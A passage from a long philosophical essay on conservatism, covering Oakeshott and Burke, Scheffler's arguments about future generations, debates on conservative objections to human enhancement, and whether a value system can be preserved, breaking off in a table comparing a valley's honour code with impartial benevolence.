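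Friendship is an important example for Oakeshott, as it is in Cohen's essay. He thinks it reasonable to keep changing butchers until we get the meat we like. But in his view, someone who drops friends for failing to meet requirements has misunderstood friendship, because friends enjoy each other as they are and don't try to change each other.

People with this disposition see some loss in every change, even one they have reason to welcome. *A Shott in the Dark* (Monk 2021) quotes Oakeshott's remark that they feel "the grief of loss" more acutely than the excitement of novelty. Oakeshott gives the example of the Masai, who had to leave their old country for a reserve in Kenya and gave the names of their old hills, plains and rivers to the new ones. The townspeople in West Germany did something similar when they asked for their old winding streets in a new valley.

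Oakeshott thinks conservatives should be wary of innovation, meaning deliberate change. In a passage quoted in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack 2009), he says that an innovation always changes more than its supporters intended, and that the gains and losses won't fall equally on everyone. Because the loss is certain and the gain only possible, he places the "onus of proof" on the would-be innovator. He also prefers innovations that resemble growth, remedy a particular defect, and happen slowly enough for people to see the results and adjust.

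Oakeshott argues that any innovation brings a certain loss, because it takes away something familiar, and only a possible gain, because we can't be sure what will happen. If the innovator proved that the new arrangement would be better, the gain would no longer be in doubt, but people would still lose what they were attached to. Oakeshott's conservatives, like Cohen's, may therefore turn down a known improvement, since they prefer "the convenient to the perfect". Oakeshott doesn't say how large an improvement would change their minds.

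Gauthier, in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, quotes Oakeshott's view that the conservative disposition will be weak or absent if the present is "arid", and strongest in people who have much to enjoy and might lose it. People whose lives contain little worth keeping are not mistaken to want change, and Oakeshott gives them no reason to protect what more fortunate people enjoy.

### Conservatism without ancestors

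Oakeshott left out most of what Burke had used to support his own politics. In a chapter of Garnett's *Conservative Moments* (2018), Efraim Podoksik explains that Oakeshott's conservative doesn't need to believe that society is an organism, that human beings are sinful, or that kings and the Church of England deserve special loyalty. Oakeshott also didn't appeal to a providential order. He thought we could learn more about the conservative disposition from Montaigne, Pascal, Hobbes and Hume than from Burke.

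Oakeshott started from the fact that people in modern societies want to make their own choices, and that these choices often conflict. He thought government should act like an umpire, keeping the peace by enforcing familiar rules rather than leading people towards a common goal. Someone could therefore be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. Burke's view of the state as a partnership in every virtue is far more ambitious.

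Because Oakeshott doesn't appeal to ancestors or providence, he has less to say about what the living should pass on. The unborn aren't yet familiar with anything, and they will probably grow attached to whatever they find. If one generation replaces its parliament with something quite different, its grandchildren may defend the replacement for the same reasons that their ancestors might have defended the parliament. An earlier essay, *The Political Economy of Freedom*, is closer to Burke. Podoksik points out that it treats "a diffusion of authority between past, present and future" as one way a free society avoids concentrating power. On this view, tradition restrains the living roughly as courts restrain a government, but it doesn't give the dead final authority.

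Cohen differs from Burke and Oakeshott about which things deserve protection. His principle covers even a five-minute-old picture, which is too new to be inherited or familiar. Oakeshott's conservative might be fonder of a mediocre café that has been on the corner for twenty years than of the picture. Burke would defend an ancient charter that had fallen out of use, if people still remembered and could revive it.

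Burke and Cohen also disagree about injustice. Burke counts a hereditary peerage as part of the inheritance, and he tells the poor that they can never remove the inequality of civil life. Cohen put justice first, so he would have asked whether the peerage was just before asking how long it had lasted.

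## Does concern for future people rest on preserving what we value?

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Samuel Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about later generations come from what we already value. Oakeshott's account of conservatism may seem to imply the opposite. His conservative enjoys what is familiar, and no one can be familiar with people who haven't been born, so people who favour existing things might be expected to care less about the future than people who simply want as much value as possible. Scheffler's book developed from three lectures he gave at Oxford in 2015, and its argument builds on two thought experiments about human extinction that he had presented earlier.

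### Two ways for humanity to end

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became part of the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. Suppose you know that you will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death.

Most of us would care about the asteroid even though we wouldn't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. Few of us would decide whether to welcome it by weighing the joy it would end against the cruelty. Scheffler thinks this suggests that we don't care only about the best consequences. Most of us would be dismayed that particular people, institutions and ways of life were about to disappear. He calls this the conservative side of valuing, and sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting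 it to last.

Many activities would also seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher might understandably give up, because a cure could be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. Yet she now works contentedly on a cure that may arrive only after her death, so the prospect of her own death doesn't make the work seem pointless in the way that everyone else's would.

The asteroid kills the people we love, so we might be dismayed only for their sake. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet James's characters grow listless, and even music, food and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler needs only a weaker claim, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. It holds that people in an infertile world would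 lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He expects they would still want relief from severe pain and would probably still value their friends.

The last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age, which would be a selfish reason for despair. Scheffler replies that we would still see infertility as a catastrophe if robots could provide the care. That seems right, though he admits it is a guess about psychology. Even if the guess is correct, it shows only that we *treat* the value of our activities as depending on a human future, and we could be mistaken. Scheffler doubts that we are mistaken about cancer research but is less sure about scholarship.

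Another problem comes from Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. Humanity will end some day, yet most of us carry on. Scheffler's explanation is that we don't know how to think about billions of years. This may be true, but it leaves open whether we are reasonable to be calm about distant extinction or just unable to imagine it.

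### Four reasons

In the later book, Scheffler examines the reasons for these reactions. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, describe four kinds of reasons, which Scheffler presents as mostly separate from moral duty.

Reasons of interest arise because many activities are worth more to us if humanity continues. For example, a philosopher wants to contribute to a discussion that others will take up, and would get less from writing if nobody would ever read it. This reason depends on the philosopher's existing attachment to philosophy. Someone who cared only about private pleasures would have little such reason.

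If we love humanity, we have reasons of love to care about future people. People are distressed at the thought of a friend they love coming to harm, and Scheffler thinks many of us feel something similar about the human race. Someone who had completed all their own projects could still grieve on learning that no more children would be born.

Reasons of valuation concern everything else we value that would vanish along with us. Scheffler's examples include beautiful singing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. If we value singing, we want people to go on singing, which they can do only if humanity survives. He concludes that "the future of humanity is the future of value".

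Reasons of reciprocity are the least familiar, since later people can't do anything for us in return. They depend on us for things like a habitable climate, but Scheffler thinks we also depend on them, because our activities would lose value and we would be distressed if they were never going to exist. Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this mutual dependence gives us a non-moral reason. We depend on later people in this way only because we already care about them and about projects that will outlast us, so reciprocity relies on the same attachments as the other reasons.

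Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is the most basic of Scheffler's four reasons for caring about future people. We wouldn't devote ourselves to projects whose benefits come after our deaths unless we already cared what happened then. If so, Scheffler has fewer independent reasons than his list implies, and much of his case depends on whether we are right to love humanity.

### A bias towards what exists

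Scheffler's reasons start from things that exist now or existed in the past, so a critic may accuse him of an arbitrary bias toward the present and past. In *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, the last of the Oxford lectures, he answers that he can't see what the alternative would be. On his account, attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can be as attached to children they haven't conceived as to the children they have. We could try to give up attachment, but then we would be objecting to attachment itself rather than to its temporal bias.

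This is a good answer to anyone who wants us to *feel* the same about all times, but a weaker one to anyone who wants us to *decide* as if all times mattered equally. A town council can't love an unmade statue, but it can give the pleasure of people who would see that statue in 2150 as much weight as the pleasure of people who see the old one today. Scheffler also needs to claim that attachments we are right to have give us reasons beyond total pleasure. He accepts that some of our reasons to care about later generations don't depend on attachment, though he thinks these are weaker.

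Cohen's conservatism gives us a reason to keep existing things, but it doesn't obviously give us a reason to create anything. Scheffler's conservatism starts from what people value, and much of this consists of activities that survive only if newcomers take them up. A choir that recruits nobody, unlike a bronze statue, will be gone within a lifetime. So if we want to preserve choral singing, we have a reason to want singers who don't yet exist. Scheffler adds that human beings have always invented new ways of living, so anyone who wants to preserve humanity also wants this invention to continue.

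### Can attachment replace impartial concern?

On the rival view, later people matter as much as we do, however we feel about them. Greaves (2019), in a review of *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, shows that even a tiny increase in extinction risk can then matter a great deal. On an estimate Greaves calls fairly conservative, we can expect 10¹⁶ future people if humanity doesn't die out early. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million therefore reduces the expected number of future lives by 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷, or a billion. Greaves treats this loss as comparable to killing a tenth of the population over the next century.

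Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes the concern we already have. If we should worry about later generations because we love humanity, we can still ask why we should love humanity, which is nearly the same question. Reasons of interest offer something new if they are selfish, but Greaves finds it "grotesque" to give much weight to whether the future makes us feel better about our own lives when so many lives are at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading and says we have an interest in later people's survival partly *because* they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to reasons of love, or to the fact that future people matter.

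The complaint that Scheffler only describes our attachments isn't decisive. If someone asks why you spent the evening at a hospital, "my sister is there" shows that you care about her and also gives a reason for going. Scheffler thinks attachments to humanity can give reasons in the same way, if humanity is worth being attached to. But he has to explain why it is, and Meijers and Wolters doubt he can do this without appealing to morality.

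Greaves suspects that the reasons of love and valuation ultimately come from the impartial facts: future people matter, and because we are fairly decent, they also matter to us. But Handfield, in a paper on how our species should end, argues that the main reasons to prolong it will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, while impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it sooner. If the two kinds of reason can conflict in this way, attachment can't simply be the same thing as impartial concern.

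They also differ about population size. If everyone flourishes in two equally long futures, but one has ten times as many people in each generation, then the larger future is ten times as good for someone who adds up welfare. Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue in good conditions, and Meijers and Wolters think this may imply that the number of people doesn't matter. He therefore avoids some hard puzzles about population size, but gives little help to anyone choosing between a larger population and a better-off one.

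Even if Scheffler's reasons are distinct, they may be minor. Meijers and Wolters compare them to non-moral reasons for people in rich countries to end global poverty. Such reasons could well exist, but they would be trivial compared with the badness of poverty itself. Meijers and Wolters also suggest how Scheffler could strengthen his case. If justice requires us to protect our contemporaries' ability to lead lives they find worthwhile, and that ability depends on there being a human future, then we owe it to *one another* to protect the future.

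### What the thought experiments can prove

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that we have reason to hope humanity survives us but denies that this hope must be conservative. Someone who values only good experiences can be distressed by how much the last generation would suffer, and can want human history to be long so that more people have good lives. Such a person might also keep up a musical tradition, but only because music is good, not because earlier generations handed it down.

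Cholbi also questions whether valuing something involves wanting to preserve it, since we can value childhood without wanting to remain children. This example counts against the simplest version of that claim, but Scheffler can reply that people who value childhood want future people to have childhoods, just as people who value singing want new songs and singers. The reply doesn't answer Cholbi's main point, which is that extinction would destroy everything we are attached to and also prevent anything better from replacing it, so conservatives and maximisers will both be appalled by it. They disagree only when one valuable way of life gives way to another. Cholbi allows that Scheffler may have meant only that our reactions are evidence of conservatism, but they are weak evidence if maximisers would react the same way.

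Scheffler also infers from the infertility case that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. His reason is that everyone now alive will die before long and nobody treats this as a global emergency, but we would treat the end of births as one.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that this doesn't follow, because in the infertile world the present generation both dies and isn't replaced. Suppose you are crossing a waterless desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Having both is worth 110 to you, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because you will die. If you lose the apples and then the oranges, the first loss is 10 and the second is 100. It doesn't follow that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, since having only the apples might also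 be worth 100. In the same way, the loss of future generations may seem so terrible partly because we have already accepted our own deaths.

A fair test would compare the world as it is with one in which everybody now alive lives for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, but has no successors. Hiller suspects that many people would choose the second. Scheffler considered a more direct choice, between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person left. He would choose to die sooner, though partly because he thinks life alone would have almost no value. In a variant he credits to Niko Kolodny, choosing the longer life means living to old age in company, with humanity dying out when you do. Someone who still chose the earlier death would show real concern for the future, but would give up only some years of one life, much less than Hiller's test demands.

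Hiller thinks social scientists should investigate what people would choose, and notes that economists find we give later generations much less weight than we give ourselves. None of this undermines the four reasons in Scheffler's later book, and Hiller does not object to them. But it does make it less likely that we care about the future more than our behaviour suggests.

### Humanity as the thing to preserve

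A conservative can argue for humanity's survival without relying on what people happen to care about. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to keep the species going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, links the second reason with Cohen because it treats humanity as something existing that deserves to be preserved.

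Frick's approach suits people who think that creating an extra happy person doesn't in itself make the world better. They can say that extinction is bad because it destroys something valuable, though not because it prevents trillions of happy lives. The value belongs to humanity, so even a misanthrope has a reason to preserve it. This offers an answer to Greaves's question about why we should love humanity. A sceptic can still ask what gives the species final value and, as with the chalk drawing, why that value calls for making the species last.

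It is also unclear what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, an essay on the constitution and value of humanity, discusses a case in which each human generation has to start from scratch because it doesn't know that any earlier one existed. Frick says that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If he is right, preserving humanity requires some continuity of memory or culture as well as descent, and we need to know how much.

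### Successors with other standards

Suppose there are two possible futures a thousand years from now, each with as many people as today and the same level of welfare. In the first, people still sing in choirs, read philosophy and look after some of our statues. In the second, they have given all this up for pursuits we would find baffling, and flourish by their own standards. Someone who cares impartially about welfare has no reason to prefer the first future, and should prefer the second if its people are slightly better off.

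Scheffler's reasons mostly favour the first future. Reasons of valuation favour it directly, because what we value continues only in that future. Our interests also favour it if we are philosophers who hope for readers, though a cancer researcher may be content with any successors who can still get cancer. Love of humanity supports both futures. Scheffler says it matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't predict and wouldn't always welcome. He thinks a new species of non-human persons would be at best a partial consolation.

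He could add that we value human inventiveness, and that the second future may contain more of it. That is some reason to welcome new standards, at least if they grow out of the old ones as new music grows out of earlier music. But it is a reason to want people to keep creating, whatever they create. Someone who loves choral singing, not just creativity in general, will find little comfort in hearing that their descendants gave it up for something they enjoyed more.

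## Does conservatism give a reason against altering human beings?

Our descendants might give up choral singing because tastes change, or because somebody altered their genes or brains and singing no longer appealed to them. Pugh and colleagues use Eric Juengst's definition of an enhancement as an alteration that improves people "beyond what is necessary to sustain or restore good health". For example, a pill might make a clever person cleverer, lift a healthy person's mood, lengthen life or keep a couple in love.

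Cohen wrote only a few lines on the subject, mainly about envy and about the man who replaces his body bit by bit. Pugh and colleagues develop these remarks into an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings as they now are have value.
2. We have some reason to keep an existing valuable thing as the particular thing it is, even when something better could take its place.
3. Flaws such as envy belong to the package of features that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures they are.
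4. Enhancement would exchange that package for a better one.
5. So we have some reason not to enhance human beings, even when doing so would improve them.

A second version relies on personal value. Human nature is ours because our species developed it over a long shared history, and this gives us a reason to keep it even if an outsider would find nothing special in it.

Opponents of enhancement, often called bioconservatives, usually argue that human nature is intrinsically valuable or that scientists shouldn't play God. Critics ask why features that evolution happened to produce deserve so much respect. Cohen's view can answer them because it doesn't require these features to be special. If evolution had made us very different, we would have the same reason to preserve that nature. Pugh and colleagues also like the argument because it has no religious premise and allows that enhancement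 might make people better. Since Cohen's account of value also covers statues and colleges, it is hard to dismiss as an excuse for disgust at new technology.

But the second premise seems to protect only the particular people who are already alive, since a child not yet conceived has no features to preserve. Cohen was mainly worried about genetic changes to future people. The argument could cover future people if humanity itself is an existing thing with final value, as Frick believes, but then we need to know which changes humanity can survive.

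### Five replies

Pugh and colleagues give five reasons why the argument can't support a general objection to enhancement. The first is that other values may outweigh the conservative reason. Cohen put justice first, and nobody earns their genes, so his luck egalitarianism seems to support genetic enhancement for people with fewer natural talents. But a society could instead compensate them with money or better schools. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have also argued that we may have to make people more moral to prevent a small group from destroying humanity. Even if both examples succeed, they show only that the conservative reason can be outweighed, which Cohen accepted.

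Some enhancements also preserve what is valuable. In one hypothetical case, Edward's father dies at 72, regretting the many things he never did, so Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him thirty more years. The drugs protect his memory, hearing and strength, much as masons protect an old building by replacing worn stone. If Edward is worth preserving, a conservative should welcome the drugs. The normal human lifespan rose dramatically in the last century, and hardly anyone thinks this counted against the medicine responsible, which weakens the objection that the normal lifespan is itself worth keeping. Anyone who thinks the present span is ideal also has to explain why both a longer and a shorter one would be worse, as Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test requires.

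Pugh and colleagues notice a strange consequence of this reply, which is that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over creating new generations. Scheffler's lovers of choral singing needed newcomers because singers die, but a choir of people like Edward could go much longer without newcomers.

In another of their examples, Charles's pathological envy is damaging his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. It would be odd to approve of the therapy but object to the drug. Cohen could agree, since he was defending envy as a trait of humanity and Charles is changing only himself. But if enough people had reasons as good as Charles's, their separate choices would bring about the result Cohen didn't want.

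Not every improvement shows disrespect for what was there before. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations, and people don't see this as a loss. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it doesn't rupture our sense of heritage. All Souls College could go from quills to typewriters to computers and remain the same college, but turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. Sudden changes are more likely to cause a rupture, though a gradual change can still be disrespectful. Pugh and colleagues admit that the idea is opaque, and tentatively suggest that it favours pills that adjust the brain's own chemistry over synthetic body parts. That seems doubtful, because an artificial hip leaves its owner much the same person, while a pill might take away someone's ability to grieve.

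The fourth reply is that people can improve themselves, for example through education, without losing their identity. Only changes to central features would threaten it. Robert Sparrow thinks arguments for enhancement have the absurd implication that we should make all newborns female. Pugh and colleagues say that the conservative bias gives us a reason to reject such a policy even if the outcome would be better. This concedes part of the argument they are criticising. Like Cohen, they also don't list the central features.

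The last reply concerns loyalty. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu quote the philosopher Bernard Williams's warning that hopes for self-improvement "can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". They answer that improving something is different from replacing it. An adulterer replaces a spouse, but Charlotte isn't disloyal when she hopes that Charles will become less envious, and parents can love a child as it is and still try to teach it better habits. This is convincing when the same person lives through the change. But when parents edit the genes of children they haven't yet conceived, no existing person improves. We can say that *humanity* improves only if we already know that the result would still be humanity in the sense that matters.

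### Partiality to our own kind

These replies still leave a reason against sudden, radical changes to whatever is central to us. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), the same three philosophers try to find a stronger basis for this reason. Most people think you may save your mother from a burning building before a stranger, even though the stranger matters just as much. Perhaps we may similarly favour human nature because it is ours. But people have also favoured their own race or sex, so a defender of this partiality has to explain why species is different.

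Williams thought that no explanation was needed. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we rush to help without asking anything more about them. Pugh and colleagues reply that we would feel much less urgency if we heard that these human beings were permanently unconscious. In their view, we rush to help because the victims are persons, beings with capacities such as self-consciousness and autonomy. If we had to choose between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person, they think we should save the alien, and that partiality to humanity can decide the matter only when both are persons.

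To justify even this much, they adapt Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty to one's nation. Hurka thinks that partiality depends on a shared history and on the good that came of it. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but it was evil, so it doesn't justify partiality between them. A clone of your wife might have all her good qualities, but you would have no history with the clone. Human beings share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and that history has produced science and art as well as a great deal of evil.

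Even a reason that only breaks ties might justify refusing to replace ourselves with superior "post-humans", because a being we never create isn't harmed. This reason wouldn't count against Edward's drugs, which preserve human capacities, or against enhancements within the normal human range. It might not even rule out a complete transformation, if it were a gradual one. On some theories, you are the same person you were at five because overlapping chains of memories and beliefs connect you to that child, even if you now remember nothing from that age. Similarly, each generation could resemble the one before it, even if the last was nothing like the first.

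This makes continuity very easy to satisfy. The foresters who replaced each dying tree with a faster-growing species also kept an unbroken chain. Shared history may not exclude post-humans either, since our enhanced grandchildren would inherit all of our history, whereas the alien has none of it. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that the account needs further defence, without which partiality to humanity might just be prejudice in favour of our own species.

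### What happens to a marriage

In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies applies Cohen's idea to our close relationships, which are more definite than human nature. Even people who doubt that the idea applies to statues usually want to be with their particular partner rather than with whoever would be the best company.

Davies starts from a worry raised by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement but opposes "radical" enhancement, which would take us far beyond present human abilities. Agar fears that radical enhancement would make us stop caring about things we value now, and that we wouldn't mind afterwards. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens turn people into emotionless "pod people", who are content with the change. Agar thinks it would be a mistake to become one, even if you knew you would be glad later. A chess player with a powerful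 brain chip might likewise win more prizes but miss the experience of developing the skill, which is part of what makes chess worth playing.

A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Romans who feared Christianity and Americans who defended segregation also thought that a change would destroy their basic values. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting our alarm at such changes. But the pod people can't think about their new values or give reasons for them, as people who gave up segregation could.

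Agar says we should protect *human* values, but Davies thinks a value is worth protecting if it matters greatly to the person who has it. For example, a young radical may have good reason to avoid becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalism is not inhuman.

Agar imagines that one partner in a couple becomes vastly more intelligent. The pastimes they shared now bore her, and she relates to her partner much as an adult relates to a child. If both partners enhance themselves, their new interests may diverge. Davies finds this too gloomy, since someone who outgrows Bach may still love music, and very clever people can enjoy food, sport and travel with anyone. Still, radical cognitive enhancement could damage relationships, so people who treasure theirs have some reason to avoid it, though its benefits might outweigh that reason.

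Agar also thinks that people who didn't age would have so much life to lose that they would avoid ordinary risks and become isolated. Suppose that a trip to the cinema carries a one in ten million chance of death. If you have 40 years left, you lose about two minutes of life on average by going, and if you have 900 years left, you lose about 47 minutes. These figures are invented, but they suggest that even someone who calculates carefully might go to see a good film. Davies adds that people seldom calculate this way, and that they will want company more the longer they go without it.

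Davies argues that, even if Agar's prediction were right, fear of accidents would change the circumstances in which the couple can enjoy their love, whereas greater intelligence might end the love itself. Similarly, a hunter who gives up shooting tigers because it is illegal still wants to shoot them, but one who comes to see it as cruel does not. Davies concludes that the conservative bias gives us a reason against radical cognitive enhancement but not against radical anti-ageing treatment. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a relationship also consists of what people do together, and can end through neglect while both partners still love each other.

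### Changing people to keep their way of life

Edward and Charles altered themselves to preserve something valuable. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, extends this reasoning to a whole way of life and argues that conservatives should prioritize developing enhancements. Danaher assumes that we ought to maintain our present values even if a future set might be better. This claim is bolder than Cohen's because it concerns values themselves as well as valuable things.

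Danaher thinks debates about enhancement wrongly assume everything else will stay the same. Machines are taking over more tasks, and whenever they do a task better than people, employers, officials and private individuals have a reason to hand it over. People then lose the achievement of doing it themselves, and their skills may decline, which gives them still more reason to rely on machines. Enhancement could interrupt this process by keeping people good enough at the task. Besides work and personal achievement, Danaher wants to protect democratic government, which suffers when citizens can't understand the automated decisions that affect them.

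In one example, a surgeon has spent a lifetime mastering precise movements and learning how the body works. The hospital then buys robots that are more precise, tire less and always have the latest medical knowledge. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses work that gave life much of its meaning, and a guaranteed income would replace only the salary. Danaher says the hospital could have invested instead in drugs that steady surgeons' hands, reduce fatigue and help them absorb new research. Patients would still benefit, and the surgeon would keep the work.

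A conservative might prefer to resist both the robots and the drugs. Danaher agrees that this would probably be ideal but doubts it is feasible, since capitalism rewards automation and the technology is already part of everyday life. Automation may also be developing much faster than enhancement, but Danaher thinks this makes enhancement more urgent.

However urgent enhancement is, people may not be able to keep up. If the robots improve every year, the surgeon will need stronger drugs every year. Davies compares endless enhancement to walking along an infinite beach that gets slightly nicer the further you go. Sensible people pick a spot and sit down, even though the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The surgeon can't stop enhancing without losing the job, and after enough enhancements, little may be left of the person whose way of life the drugs were supposed to protect. Conservatism can therefore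 favour changing people when staying the same would destroy what they value, but only while the change destroys less of it.

### Who agrees to the change

Unlike a statue, Charles can decide for himself whether to be improved, in his case by losing his envy. Pugh and colleagues consider two accounts of why he might have a reason to keep it. If personal value depends on his caring about the trait, he has no such reason once he wants to be rid of it. If his relationship to his own nature is enough to give the trait personal value, he may have a reason to keep it whether he cares about it or not. Even then, the reason would be for Charles to weigh, and it wouldn't obviously entitle anyone to stop him from getting rid of his envy.

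People have to consent before they are changed, because pod people would be glad afterwards whether or not they had agreed. Their consent also has to be free. Pugh and colleagues accept that armed forces might be among the first to impose enhancements, and a surgeon who must take drugs or lose a career is under pressure too. And if one partner in a marriage chooses an enhancement that may end their love, the other could lose the marriage without having chosen anything.

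Whether parents edit their child's genes before birth or leave them alone, the child hasn't agreed to the choice. The parents can't defer to the child's attachment to its own nature, because the child hasn't formed that attachment yet. They may be attached to human nature as they know it, including envy, but the child will have to live with their decision.

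## Can a whole system of values be preserved like a valuable object?

A value system consists of the connected standards, priorities and ways of valuing by which a person or society judges what is good. Parents pass on their values, like their genes, without their children's prior agreement. Danaher's case for enhancement assumed that we owe loyalty to our present values. Cohen's examples of statues, colleges and friends don't establish this, because a value system may not be the same kind of thing.

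Imagine a mountain valley whose people live by hospitality and honour. Any traveller who knocks at a door, even an enemy, receives the best food in the house, a bed and the family's protection. A family that turns a guest away lives in disgrace for years, and a host must avenge any harm done to a guest. Their grandchildren would rather live by impartial benevolence, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally. They would still feed a hungry stranger, but they see no point in killing a sheep for a well-fed one when selling it would pay for medicine for sick children abroad.

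### What there is to preserve

The valley's hospitality is a practice, and a practice is a particular thing with a history. People began it at some time, perhaps when there were no inns on the pass, and it will end when nobody keeps it up. The standard behind it, that a host owes protection to a guest, has no such history, and neither does the standard that honesty matters. Whether honesty matters doesn't depend on how honest people are, or on how long they have sincerely believed that it does.

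So nobody can preserve or destroy a standard in the way that a town can keep or melt a statue. People can only preserve the practice of living by it, for example by teaching it to their children. Someone who thinks that people create moral standards by accepting them would disagree, since on that view a standard disappears with the last person who accepts it. But even then, the standard lasts exactly as long as the practice, so people would still preserve the standard by preserving the practice.

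A conservative might care about this valley's own tradition of hospitality or about hospitality of this kind. Nebel draws the same distinction for pleasant sensations. If the people of the next valley follow the same code, this kind of hospitality will survive when the grandchildren give it up, but this valley's tradition, with its songs and stories of famous hosts, will be lost.

### Why follow a tradition?

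In "The Normativity of Tradition", an essay that the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler* reprints at length, Samuel Scheffler describes a dilemma about acting on tradition. Suppose a woman takes in a stranger because her family always has. The fact that people did something in the past can't by itself be a reason to do it again, or we would have a reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. But if her reason is that strangers need shelter, the tradition seems to add nothing.

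Scheffler answers with twelve considerations that can favour following a tradition. Some are practical. Custom draws on more experience than one host could gather in a lifetime, and it settles how long a guest may stay, which a general principle of generosity leaves open. Others are personal. The woman may be loyal to a grandmother who cared about the custom, or the custom may be so much a part of her that abandoning it would feel like betraying herself.

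Several of the considerations concern time. Scheffler thinks "we are all homeless in time" because we can return to a place we have made our home, but not to a period of our lives. Someone who orders the same coffee at the same café every morning gets some relief from this, because each visit feels connected to the ones before and after it. A tradition extends the connection beyond a single life. The woman sets the table as people did before she was born, and as she expects others to do after her death. She belongs to what Scheffler calls a "custodial chain" of people who receive values from their predecessors and try to preserve and extend them.

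Many of these reasons depend on the tradition actually existing, much as Cohen's reason depends on the statue existing. Scheffler adds that people outside a tradition may not share them. The woman has these reasons, but a granddaughter who never took to the custom may not. Such reasons could also support impartial benevolence, once several generations had handed it on.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, notes that Scheffler explains why people treat traditions as giving them reasons but leaves open whether traditions can ever bind us. Kumar argues that the explanation doesn't show that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. Conventions are useful as means to other goods, and loyalty to a grandmother is loyalty to her rather than to a tradition. People who identify with a tradition usually identify with only some of its values. A family, or even knowing that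 we share genes with our ancestors and descendants, might connect us with the past and future as well as a tradition does.

The comparison with genes isn't convincing, because the woman's genes could survive in descendants who turned away every stranger, and that would be little comfort to her. But Kumar also observes that a custodial chain needn't stay within one tradition, since artists often find their predecessors in foreign traditions. So the grandchildren could see themselves as heirs to everyone who has ever helped a distant stranger, and then they too would have a past to be loyal to.

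### Applying the four grounds

Existential conservatism gives us a reason to preserve the valley's tradition if the tradition has final value, as its generosity and courage suggest. But it can't give us a reason to prefer the old standard itself. If standards are correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone believes, the standard of honour is no older than the standard of benevolence, and neither is an existing standard that the other would replace. And once the valley has lived by benevolence for a generation, the principle will support keeping benevolence, just as it supported keeping the town's new statue over the old one.

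Attitudinal conservatism gives people a reason to preserve what they value, provided it is worth valuing. But a host who follows a code of hospitality mainly values the guests, and someone who cared only about guests could let the code go if the guests would fare just as well without it. People must also value the code itself to have this reason to preserve it. Many do, especially when they see their way of life disappearing, and the argument succeeds for them. It doesn't give the same reason to grandchildren who value something else.

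The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* suggests how much such a loss might matter to people. It describes a case in which, soon after your death, disease and violence destroy your culture, and people who care little for its religion, language or achievements take over the land. It raises the question of whether this would be so different from Scheffler's case, in which everyone dies. But because most of the population dies in this example too, we can't tell how much of our horror is about the culture. The grandparents in the valley may grieve even though nobody dies there.

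Object-affecting conservatism supports preserving the tradition only if the tradition is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival is good for it. People do say that traditions flourish or decline, so perhaps a tradition can fare well or badly, as Nebel thinks a friendship can. But a standard can't, since it makes no sense to say that the last century was bad for the proposition that hosts should protect their guests. Even for the tradition, it is hard to know whether keeping every feast the same would be better than letting young cooks change the recipes. And if the tradition can survive only through revenge killings, its survival is very bad for the people who live by it.

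The attachment account applies most easily, since it requires only familiarity, and people are deeply familiar with the standards by which they judge their neighbours. Old people in the valley would suffer if nobody around them understood why an insult to a guest mattered. This is a good reason to make changes slowly, but here too the reason weakens as attachments shift. The benefits of contentment also count for less here. People may be happier if they never wonder whether another house would suit them better, but they may kill someone if they never question whether revenge is wrong.

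### By whose standard is the new system better?

The valley's old way of life and its possible replacement may get very different scores depending on who scores them. The numbers below are again invented, and Δ is the extra weight that an existing thing receives.

| Standard used | Hospitality and honour | Impartial benevolence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grandparents' | 100 | 60 | Keep the old way, because changing would lose 40 |
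| The grandchildren's | 70 | 100 | Change, because changing would gain 30 |
| An independent one | 100 | 105 | Keep the old way only if Δ is at least 5 |

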